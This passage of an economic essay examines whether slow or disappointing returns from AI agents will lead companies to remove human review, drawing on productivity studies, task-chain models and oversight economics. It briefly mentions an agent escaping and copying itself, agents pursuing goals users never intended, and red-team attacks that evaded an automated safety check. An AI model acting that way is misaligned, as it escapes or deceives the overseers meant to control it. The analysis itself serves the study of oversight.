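Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked whether AI could already explain slow growth in 2017. US output had grown 0.55 percentage points a year more slowly in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007, equivalent to about $107 billion in 2017. Recorded corporate investment in AI was $26–39 billion, so for AI to explain the gap, companies would have needed to make $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment for each recorded dollar. They thought this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when AI investment was much smaller.

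Their argument that this is plausible rests on an earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang, in which each dollar of recorded computer investment was associated with as much as $11.80 of stock market value. The estimate was imprecise, with a standard error of about $4. Share prices also reflect market power and investors' hopes. If investors expect too much from AI, this method will count their optimism as hidden capital, and an expected return will look like a measured one.

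The J-curve makes productivity statistics weak evidence for either side. Syverson writes in his essay for the Economic Innovation Group that even persistently slow measured growth would not show that AI was having no effect. But a technology that never pays off would produce the same early dip, because companies would spend just as much trying to use it.

### Acemoglu's case for small gains

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects gains from AI to be small as well as slow. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu multiplied the share of work that AI will affect by the saving on that work:

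- AI could affect tasks that make up about 20% of US work by value.
- Companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years, which is 4.6% of all work.
- AI would cut the labour cost of those tasks by 27%, an average from experiments with writing and customer service.
- Labour accounts for a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving on them is about 14.4%.

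Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a rise in total factor productivity of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu reduced the estimate to below 0.53% to allow for tasks that are harder to learn than those in the experiments.

Those experiments tested AI that helped people with their work, before agents that could complete long tasks were widely used. If companies found AI profitable for every task in the 20%, the same calculation would give about 2.9%. If AI also saved twice as much labour on each task, the result would be almost 6%. The calculation also leaves out entirely new products. US labour productivity has grown faster since mid-2022 than it did in the 2010s, but Syverson notes that the acceleration began when AI investment was still small.

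Gains can also be small on average but large in some departments. If agents halve the cost of work that makes up 2% of a company's costs, total costs fall by only 1%. But the manager in charge of that work has saved half their budget and has good reason to give the agents more to do. Acemoglu's estimate could be right for the economy and still be a poor guide to the departments where the pressure to drop oversight is greatest.

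### Why high-stakes uses might come last

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the history of slow adoption to the risks of AI. A developer can improve a model quickly, but a hospital still needs a suitable product, trained staff and regulatory approval to use it. They argue in a 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which leaves many opportunities to control it after developers build it.

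Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, could make millions of harmless mistakes in a few hours. Developers of self-driving cars also had to learn from experience, but they had to expand their trials gradually to avoid endangering people, and this took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor think agents face a milder version of this problem even in customer service or travel booking, where errors still cost money.

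Their other evidence comes from about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, including criminal risk and child maltreatment. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say these uses have multiplied. Institutions were slow to adopt complex models but still used simpler ones in decisions with serious consequences.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the need for caution with a tool that the health software company Epic built to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor had spotted the sepsis first. But hospitals were already using the tool when its weakness came to light, so the case also suggests that the need for caution doesn't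 always delay deployment. The tool only raised alerts, though, and left treatment to doctors.

In this account, danger and regulation slow adoption regardless of the returns. Restraint that comes from fear of accidents or from regulation can last longer than restraint that comes from low returns, which should weaken once agents become profitable.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect people to go on approving every action an AI agent takes. They think that reviewers usually start to approve actions without properly checking them, or that companies requiring approval lose business to a less safe competitor. In effect, they expect autonomy to rise while companies rely more on audits, live monitoring, narrow access and automatic cut-offs, because they think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business.

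Their AI as Normal Technology guide also treats the economic and safety arguments as largely separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. Even on their view, then, slow economic effects are not enough to show that AI will be safe.

In more recent writing, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace of AI's effects to be limited more by human and organisational change than by AI's capabilities. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds unless there is a sharp break such as recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that even if the effects arrive gradually at first, this would not show that AI will continue to behave like older technologies.

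### Whether slow adoption protects the riskiest uses

Slow adoption reduces some risks. Suppose each company that gives agents unreviewed control of live systems has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year. If 400 companies do so, we should expect four accidents a year, but if only 50 do, we should expect one every two years, which gives everyone else time to learn from it.

But the first 50 companies may not be typical. A company that underestimates the harm from its agents will think autonomy worthwhile sooner than one that estimates it correctly, so many early adopters have probably made this mistake. If the first 50 companies each have a 5% chance of an accident per year and the other 350 still have a 1% chance, the first 50 would cause 2.5 of the six accidents expected each year. Keeping out the other seven-eighths of companies would then prevent only about 58% of the accidents.

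A single company can cause some kinds of harm on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a failure at a relatively inconspicuous company might cause a catastrophe, for instance if an agent escaped and copied itself, though they treat this as a separate problem, misalignment. They make a similar concession about deliberate misuse in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Slow adoption limits AI's effects on jobs, but an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company.

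High-stakes uses don't always come last. Financial firms automated high-speed trading because a faster trader can profit at a slower one's expense. Automated trading probably played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, and regulators introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers, only afterwards. Such competition can make automation attractive even if society gains little. Narayanan and Kapoor report that rivals in legal services and scientific research likewise use AI's productivity gains to compete harder without producing much more of value to society.

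Surveys of use can make AI adoption look faster than it is, because people can use a tool without relying on it much. This supports the case for a delay. About 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also say that use in risky professions is often mundane. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for help with a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures predate the wide use of agents.

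Software can still spread faster than electric motors did, because a supplier can change how existing customers use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence of slow adoption, but they also report that use of these models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Users did not have to learn anything or reorganise their work. Likewise, when Anthropic made auto mode the default, many customers' coding agents could do more without approval.

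Developers may also promote autonomy before their customers profit from it. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) consider some attempts to automate all human work deeply unpromising, both technically and economically. But they think too much AI research pursues automation, partly because of economic incentives. If they are right, companies could get agents designed to work alone well before measuring any return from using them that way.

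The history of the electric motor is a better guide to how quickly companies will give agents access to their systems than to how quickly they will let agents act without approval. Connecting an agent to a company's accounts, databases and payment systems can take as long as any other change to old systems. Once the agent has that access, the company may be able to remove the approval step just by changing a setting. The online shop might spend a year deciding whether to let its agent reach the live site, and then take only an afternoon to stop reviewing the agent's repairs.

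## The view that disappointing returns push companies to remove human checks

A company that has paid for agents and sees little gain may remove human checks rather than wait for returns to improve. If the agents work quickly and then stand idle until someone approves their work, the manager who bought them can raise the return by taking people out of the process. Low returns would then lead to more autonomy, contrary to the prediction that they will delay it.

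Each prediction could hold for different companies, because returns can disappoint for different reasons. If the online shop's agent gets half its repairs wrong, removing approval would only put bad repairs on the live site sooner. If the repairs are good but wait days for an engineer to read them, approval holds back the gain. In the cost model, the review cost c is therefore low in the first case and high in the second.

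### The arithmetic of a slow step

Suppose a job takes ten hours, two of which are human review. If agents do the other eight hours of work ten times faster, that work takes 0.8 hours and the whole job takes 2.8 hours, so it is done about 3.6 times as fast as before.

| Arrangement | Hours of other work | Hours of review | Total hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
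| Agents ten times faster | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Agents infinitely fast | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Agents ten times faster, review halved | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Agents ten times faster, no review | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 12.5 |

Halving review time would speed up this company's work more than infinitely fast agents would. Review used to take 20% of the time and now takes 71%, so a manager looking for the cause of the disappointing returns will find that it is review. If an agent's work is harder to check than a colleague's and review grows to five hours, the speed-up falls to only 1.7 times.

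Agents can start the next job while the engineer reviews the last one, but the engineer still finishes only one job every two hours, however fast the agents are.

### Weak links

Economists call such a step a weak link, or an O-ring, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *The O-Ring Theory* (1993), Kremer gave each task in a production process a quality score, the share of the product's maximum value that survives the task. The scores multiply, so ten tasks at 0.95 leave about 60% of the value, and perfecting nine of them raises that only to 95%.

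Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies the idea of weak links to economic growth. Computers do arithmetic far faster than they did in the 1970s, but people still have to decide what to calculate. Jones therefore expects growth to accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links.

This argument relies on a model from *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. They also assume that the tasks companies automate next are, on average, those with the highest labour costs. They project that output will be about 4% higher by 2040, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026).

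Under the assumption about labour costs, review would be a likely target because it is the largest labour cost left in the ten-hour job. But that assumption describes an average across the economy, and replacing human reviewers with automated ones would still leave a check in place.

### Faster coding and slower shipping

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence that human steps limit the gains from AI. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who used autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) but published only 30% more releases (finished versions that users can install).

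| Output | Increase with autocomplete | Further increase with agents that a developer supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with new effort, from people or AI. If output at one stage rises by a factor A and effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

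[θA^ρ + (1−θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage responds to what it receives, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily extra input from the earlier stage can replace effort. Values of about 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ fit the autocomplete results best. A σ below 1 means code is a poor substitute for the work of turning it into a product.

With those values, an infinite supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%. After all five later stages, releases would rise by about 9%, barely more than the model's estimate for autocomplete. Doubling the effort at the final stage alone would raise releases by about the same amount.

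These estimates are better evidence that a bottleneck exists than of its exact size. Demirer, Musolff and Yang call the model highly stylised, and the comparison is not a randomised experiment. For two of the three supervised agents, the estimated effect on releases was close to zero and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Counting releases also misses gains from putting more into each release.

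Review is only one of the bottlenecks. The later stages also include design and coordination, and the agents that worked alone could not publish a release. Demand may be another limit, and a company short of customers gains little by approving software faster. New apps on Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase there or on the Android and Chrome stores.

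### Longer chains, fewer checks

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to explaining why companies might remove checks. In its model, a company must complete every step of a job in order. AI succeeds at each step with a certain probability, failures are independent, and the AI tries again until it succeeds. The company can have a person check each step, or it can let AI run several steps in a row, called a chain, and have a person check only the last. For example, a data scientist's agent could fetch the data, analyse them and draft a report before anyone looks at its work.

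If t is the time a person needs to instruct the AI and check the final step, and q₁ to qₙ are the chances of success at each step, a chain takes an expected

t/(q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

of the person's time. In one of their examples, three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time, and AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. Considered separately, only the last step is worth giving to AI, and the job costs 35.4. If AI does all three and a person spends 4 units checking each final result, the job costs 15.6. The cheapest arrangement lets AI do the middle step unchecked, although it fails at that step 70% of the time.

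A check between steps can add far more work than the check itself takes. In another example, two neighbouring steps each take 8 units of work by hand and 6 to check, and AI has a 70% chance of succeeding at each. If a person has to check each step, using AI takes an average of 8.6 units per step, which is more than doing it by hand. With a single check at the end, the two steps together take 12.2 units instead of 16. A rule requiring approval after every step would remove that entire gain.

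Companies can also drop checks suddenly as AI improves. In a third example, AI quality runs from 0 to 1. The company uses no AI below 0.5. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it uses AI for the easier step and checks the result. Above that, it lets AI do both steps before anyone checks the work. After a long period of weak returns, a small improvement in the agent could therefore lead the company to remove an intermediate check.

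The model assumes that the person checking the work at the end catches every failure. Suppose the person in the three-step example wrongly accepts one failed attempt in ten. About 22% of finished jobs would be faulty, compared with 1% if a person had done the first two steps correctly. Accepting bad work saves the time needed to redo it, so the measured cost would still fall from 15.6 to 12.1, and a company that tracked only hours would record the careless checking as a productivity gain.

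Demirer, Horton and colleagues tested some of the model's predictions on business processes and occupations. They found that the steps AI carries out tend to be next to each other, and that AI is more likely to do a given step when it also does the neighbouring ones. These findings fit the idea of chains, but the tests didn't examine whether companies have dropped checks.

### What the remaining people contribute

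Automating part of a job can make the human part more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, assume that a worker divides a fixed amount of time among essential tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. They find that automating one task changes the return to automating the rest, so companies may have to adopt several tools at once to benefit. They also find that workers' income can rise while some tasks still require a person.

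Suppose an engineer divides eight hours equally among four tasks, including review, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. The finished product's quality is the four task qualities multiplied together. If a machine takes over the other three tasks at their current quality, the engineer can spend all eight hours on review, which makes both the review and the product four times as good. If the machine then takes over review at the engineer's original quality, the company saves the engineer's pay but loses the whole improvement.

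That gives a company a reason to keep its reviewers, provided it lets them use the extra time. If the company gives them four times as much work to check, they have no more time for each job than before. Gans adds in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on wages is less predictable once full automation becomes credible, because the worker may be more valuable but the company also has a better alternative.

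*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an Anthropic study by Hitzig and colleagues of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, suggests what people still contribute. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice. Sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time for novices and 28–33% of the time for people with at least intermediate expertise.

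If knowledgeable people cause these better results, removing them would lower the return. But they could contribute mainly by giving good instructions. A company might then keep them for planning and stop asking them to approve the work. The study can't separate the value of their instructions from the value of their checks, because Claude rated expertise partly by how precisely people gave directions and partly by what they asked it to verify. The study also excludes sessions that run without a person, which would show the effect of having nobody present most clearly.

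People who delegate more also have more to supervise. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of users of OpenAI's agent Codex ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. At OpenAI, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Some of that output was intermediate work that nobody needed to read, but the employee could hardly have read 13 times as much.

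### From a slow step to a missing check

This research helps locate the bottleneck, but none of the studies followed companies to see whether disappointing returns led them to remove human review. The models can't settle that question either. Demirer, Musolff and Yang assume AI output that needs review is worthless without it, so a company in their model never gains by skipping a necessary check. Demirer, Horton and colleagues keep a person at the end of every chain.

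Money already spent on agents doesn't make human review less useful. A company that paid $100,000 for its agents saves the same amount by dropping approval as a company that got them free. Disappointing returns matter if they change what managers do, for instance because someone promised the board a tenfold speed-up and has to explain why it was only 3.6-fold. This is plausible, but it depends on managers' incentives and doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

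The O-ring model also gives companies a reason to keep human checks. If dropping a check reduces the quality of one task from 0.95 to 0.76, the whole product loses a fifth of its value, however well the company does everything else. Jones warns that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they slow the benefits, because damage to a single link can do great harm. But as with the argument about high returns, such losses restrain a company only if it bears them and notices them in time.

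### Easing the bottleneck without removing review

A company can also speed up a slow check without removing it. Better tests or clearer summaries of an agent's changes might let the engineer review the ten-hour job in one hour instead of two. If the shorter review catches as many mistakes, the company gets its 5.6-fold speed-up and has less reason to drop review. If 5% of unreviewed jobs go wrong, dropping a one-hour review saves time only if each mistake takes less than 20 hours to fix, compared with 40 for a two-hour review.

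Giving agents narrower tasks can save even more time. If only a quarter of the shop's repairs involve payments, the most dangerous kind, it could review those in full and let an agent with no access to the payment system do the other three-quarters without review. Review would then average half an hour per repair, for a speed-up of 7.7.

The company could also hire more reviewers. Each job needs two hours of human work instead of ten, so a company that pays for enough review still produces five times as much per hour of labour. Hiring is a poor solution only if qualified reviewers are scarce, the agents cost too much, or customers don't want the extra output.

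MIT Sloan similarly reports that, in research on shipping code, the effect of AI tools on productivity depends on whether they ease constraints at later stages. Anthropic tells businesses that they are better placed to maintain quality while moving faster if they expand human oversight without creating bottlenecks. Johnston and colleagues argue that the value of agents depends on whether organisations can redesign their work and review around delegation. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell agents, so their advice is weak evidence of what customers will do, but it shows that sellers see an alternative to dropping review.

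These alternatives take more money and time than switching off an approval step. Easing one bottleneck also exposes the next. Demirer, Musolff and Yang find that each generation of tools has moved the human bottleneck closer to the finished product, from writing code towards reviewing and releasing it. If that continues, companies will feel the most pressure to save time at the point where an agent's mistakes reach customers.

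## The view that profit rewards careful oversight

An agent's mistakes can cost a company the most when they reach customers. People who think profit rewards careful oversight therefore expect profit-seeking companies to keep good checks at that point. Suppose the online shop's agent saves $100,000 a year in engineers' time, but its mistakes cost the shop $70,000 in refunds and lost business. The net return is $30,000. A check that costs $20,000 a year and prevents 80% of those losses would raise the net return to $66,000.

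Better checks can also let agents take on more valuable work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests that a company could require a customer-service agent to reach minimum scores for consistency and predictability before it leaves a pilot. An agent that fails stays in the pilot and earns little, so its developer has a reason to make it reliable.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) extends this reasoning to the companies that develop AI models. Businesses that build on a model pay for some of its failures, so they will pay more for access to a safer one. In this analysis, competition among those businesses generally leads the developer to invest more in safety, whereas competition in the race models leads to less investment. The result depends on the businesses bearing the cost of failures, and the analysis assumes they all work in similar ways.

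Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cite self-driving cars as an example. Waymo expanded cautiously and had the best safety results of the four companies they compare. Cruise expanded faster, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was known for a lax safety culture. Tesla was also aggressive, and the consequences for the company were still unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these outcomes. However, four companies is a small sample, and regulators, not customers, revoked Cruise's licence.

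### Why a company might leave decisions to people

A company may also keep people in charge because they work harder when their decisions count. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model a company that must give the final say to either a person or an AI. Each of them looks for a good option. The AI finds the company's favourite with probability E. The person finds their own favourite with probability e, which rises with effort. The company's favourite is worth 1 to the company and the person's is worth α, which is at most 1. Whoever has the final say uses the other's suggestion if they have found nothing themselves. The company can then expect

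- eα + (1−e)E if the person decides
- E + (1−E)eα if the AI decides

If the person made the same effort either way, the company would never lose by letting the AI decide. But people who expect the AI to overrule them have less reason to look, and Athey and colleagues describe them as falling "asleep at the wheel". Let e_H be the person's chance of finding an option when the person decides, and e_A the chance when the AI does. When E is below α, the company should let the AI decide only if

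(1−E)/(1−E/α) ≥ e_H/e_A

Suppose the AI finds the best option 70% of the time and the person's favourite is worth 0.9. With the final say, the person finds an option 39% of the time, and without it 18%. The left side is 1.35 and the right side is 2.17, so the person should decide. The company then expects 0.778, compared with 0.749 if the AI decides, even though the AI is much more likely to find a good option. (A later simplification in the paper turns the effort ratio upside down, which wrongly favours the AI in cases like this one.)

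This reason for keeping people in charge weakens as AI improves. The effort figures in the example assume that the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, and that the person values the company's favourite half as much as their own. On those assumptions, the AI should take over once E passes 0.875. When E is at least α, the AI should always decide. Athey and colleagues also find that a company may prefer a less reliable AI if that makes its staff try harder. But their model is mainly about motivation rather than careful oversight. The person looks for options instead of checking the AI's work, and the worst outcome is that nobody finds one.

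### When employees check the AI's work

Employees may not want to check an agent's work, even if their company wants them to. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a job by hand, give it to AI without checking the result, or give it to AI and check the result. The employer suffers most of the losses from failure, but the effort is the worker's.

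Let C be the worker's cost of doing the job by hand, and v the difference that success makes to the worker. The person succeeds with probability p_h and the AI with probability p_a. If using the AI costs nothing, the worker prefers unchecked AI to working by hand when

C > v(p_h − p_a)

That is, the effort saved must be worth more to the worker than the drop in the chance of success. A worker who would delegate anyway also checks the result if

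(1−p_a)(v·p_h − C)k > m

Here m is the cost per unit of effort of a small amount of checking, and k is how much each unit of that effort raises the chance of catching an error. The rest of the left side is the chance that the AI is wrong multiplied by the value of redoing the job.

In Huang and colleagues' example, v is 14, and the person succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If C is 2.5, delegating saves the worker 2.5 and loses only 1.4, which is v times the 10-point gap in success rates. The worker's skill at spotting errors runs from 0 to 1. With k set to twice that skill and m set to 1, the worker checks the AI's output only if their skill is above 0.18.

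| Skill at spotting errors | What the worker does | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any (no AI available) | Does the job by hand | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| 0.1 | Uses AI without checking | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | Uses AI and checks a little | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 1.0 | Uses AI and checks more | 4.0 | 8.5 |

The worker gains from AI in every case, but the employer gains only if the worker's skill is above about 0.37. The employer earns far more with a skilled checker than with unchecked AI, which supports the view that oversight is profitable. But the employer has to hire or train such people and give them a reason to check.

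A better AI can even make the employer worse off. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, a faster worker (C = 1) who is poor at spotting errors does the job by hand, and the employer gets 7.2. When the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the same worker delegates without checking, and the employer gets 6.2.

Huang and colleagues suggest paying workers for checking if the employer can observe it. In the example, the slower worker starts to check at a skill of 0.18, and a bonus that covers a fifth of the cost of checking lowers this threshold to 0.14. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) similarly proposes a bonus for decisions that people make independently, because a person may reasonably accept a less accurate AI's advice to save effort.

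Huang and colleagues also show how a company could fit the model to real records, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on every condition in 17 cases when working without AI and in 15 when working with it, though the readings with AI took about a third less time. This fits the worry about weak checking, but a difference of two cases could easily be due to chance.

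### Where to spend scarce review

If a company has too few reviewers, it needs to know how much work they can safely support. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calculates the smallest share of an agent's output that people must review to reach a target:

r = (m − s)/[(1 − s)c]

Here s is the agent's success rate before review, m is the minimum success rate the company will accept, and c is the share of errors that reviewers catch and correct. If the shop's agent gets 55% of repairs right, reviewers catch 65% of errors and the shop wants 80% of repairs to be right, reviewers must check 85% of all repairs. With an agent that gets 70% right, they would need to check only 51%. With the original agent and better tools that let reviewers catch 90% of errors, they would need to check 62%. If the shop wanted 90% of repairs to be right, reviewing every repair would not be enough with the original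 agent and reviewers. The shop would have to improve the agent or the review, or not give the agent this work.

Azevedo also proposes a rule for dividing oversight among tasks. The amount of delegated work to oversee is proportional to s√(s(1−s)), where s is the agent's success rate, up to a limit for each task. This amount is highest when the agent succeeds 75% of the time. It falls to about 64% of the peak at a 95% success rate, because reviewers would seldom find an error, and to 42% at a 30% success rate, because most of the work would need redoing.

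The rule treats every error as equally bad. If the agent handled payments correctly 99.9% of the time, the rule would assign them little oversight, even if the remaining errors could empty customers' accounts. A company would need to factor the size of the possible harm into the rule before using it.

Azevedo also warns of masking, in which good reviewers make a weak agent look capable. If people review all the repairs in the first example, about 84% end up right. A manager who sees only that figure may decide the agent no longer needs review, and the success rate will then fall to 55%. Azevedo recommends recording results both before and after correction, and basing the agent's permissions on the results before correction. The evidence for these ideas comes from simulations built on the same assumptions and from one reconstructed software workflow, so companies still need to test them at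 work.

### Fewer approvals without less oversight

Companies can also replace human approvals with automated checks, which can strengthen oversight if the checks stop more harm than people do. Anthropic is the most prominent supporter of this argument. The main evidence is its trial of auto mode, in which the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. It reported that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than a trial because users may choose different modes for different work, and the figures cover only flagged sessions, which an AI model graded.

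Developers can also test and improve automated checks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode and gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and others Anthropic had not seen.

People can then focus on larger decisions. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans Claude presents. The gap may partly reflect how many single actions are harmless, but it suggests that people exercise judgement when a question merits their attention. Companies can still require approval for particular actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* gives the example of letting Claude read a calendar freely while requiring approval before it sends an invitation.

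Anthropic objects to rules that require a person to approve every action, which it says would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants policy to focus on whether people can monitor agents effectively and intervene. It also asks developers to invest in monitoring after release and to train models to recognise when they are uncertain.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, because a rule requiring approval of every action would make its product less useful. It reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review. Anthropic's evidence also comes mostly from software, which it acknowledges is unusually easy to test. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

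The case for monitoring also depends on what the people who monitor can do. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) finds that they need to know the system's limits, see enough of what it does, control its behaviour and step in before small errors grow. Companies often make users responsible for safety without giving them the authority or resources to ensure it, and users risk becoming "liability sponges" who take the blame. If the shop's engineer is asleep while the agent works, a live log of its actions only helps to show what went wrong afterwards. Replacing approvals with an automated check is therefore reasonable if the check performs well on the mistakes that matter and somebody can still stop the agent in time.

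### Which failures teach companies to be careful

The profit motive encourages good oversight only if a company notices its agents' failures, sees enough of them to learn from, and pays for them. Wrong prices set by an agent in an online shop meet all three conditions. Customers complain quickly, there are many examples to study, and the shop pays the refunds.

Some failures are much harder to see. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media. After a crash, people can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds cause, and market forces have arguably done too little to make them safer. An agent that quietly sends customers' data to the wrong place may produce no complaints. Reliability scores might not reveal the problem either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent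 Reliability* warns that an agent can be consistent while pursuing goals its user never intended.

A company can learn little from rare failures even when it sees them. If the shop's agent takes 1,000 actions a week and makes a mistake in 1% of them, the shop sees ten mistakes a week and can tell within a month or so whether a new check has halved them. If one action in 100,000 causes a disaster, the shop can expect one about every two years. Even if the check halved that rate, ten years of records would contain two or three disasters instead of about five, too small a difference to show whether the check works.

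Oversight may also stop being profitable once other people bear most of the harm, as Catalini and colleagues' argument implies. Narayanan and Kapoor note that US steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety because others bore much of the cost, and that such competition ends when regulation makes companies bear the cost themselves. They expect market forces to be enough in many cases and want sector-specific safety regulation to cover the rest.

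A good reputation can protect customers only if the seller cannot easily abandon it. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) considers agents that sell services under identities with no lasting tie to an accountable person or company. If new identities are easy to get, whoever controls the agent can build up good ratings, cheat customers and start again under another name. An established shop has more to lose, because its customers know who runs the agent.

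The most severe failures may also come too late for the company to learn from them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if a very large company's accident did catastrophic damage to everyone else, it would be little consolation that the company went out of business. Their example is an agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a huge scale.

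## What statistics and company surveys show, and whether companies wait for them

High returns can push companies to drop oversight only if companies are getting those returns or expect to. If companies act before they see results, slow returns won't delay autonomous deployment. National statistics and surveys of executives offer evidence on both points, although they mostly don't separate agents from other kinds of AI.

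### Faster growth, especially in the information sector

US labour productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter alone, because output rose 3.7% while hours worked rose only 0.1%. Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

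One quarter's productivity figure is weak evidence because the Bureau of Labor Statistics often revises it. In March, the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put annualised growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%. The Bureau later cut that to 1.8%, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. It then raised its figure for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%. Each revision was at least as large as the difference between growth before 2019 and since.

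The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker in the information sector rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. The sector includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. It usually grows faster than the economy on this measure, averaging 7.7% a year since 2010 compared with 1.2%, so the latest rise was about six percentage points above the sector's average.

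The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but the St. Louis Fed's figures imply that each produced about four times as much as the average worker in early 2024. The sector therefore produced roughly 7% of output, so its extra six points of growth would add about 0.4 points to national growth. National growth was about one point above its average, so the sector could account for a large part of that increase.

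This isn't good evidence that AI makes companies more productive, because the sector sells AI as well as using it. Companies that produce AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output, according to Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. When the online shop pays for its agent, the payment adds to the seller's output whether or not the shop gains anything. Data centres also need few staff, so filling them with new chips raises output per worker even if nobody finds a better way of working.

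### Why the measures disagree

Suppose the shop's engineers repair 4% more faults per hour than last year. They may have better equipment, be working harder during a busy season, or have found a better method. Labour productivity rises by 4% in each case. Total factor productivity excludes the gain from better equipment, and a further adjustment for utilisation excludes the gain from working people and machines harder. The remaining gain is the closest the national statistics come to measuring better technology and methods.

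The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives the figures needed to split up US businesses' labour productivity growth in this way. The table averages the four quarters to the second quarter of 2026.

| Source of growth in output per hour | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| More equipment per hour worked and a more skilled workforce | 0.9 |
| Working people and equipment harder | 1.5 |
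| Everything else (utilisation-adjusted total factor productivity) | −0.4 |
| Total growth in labour productivity | 2.0 |

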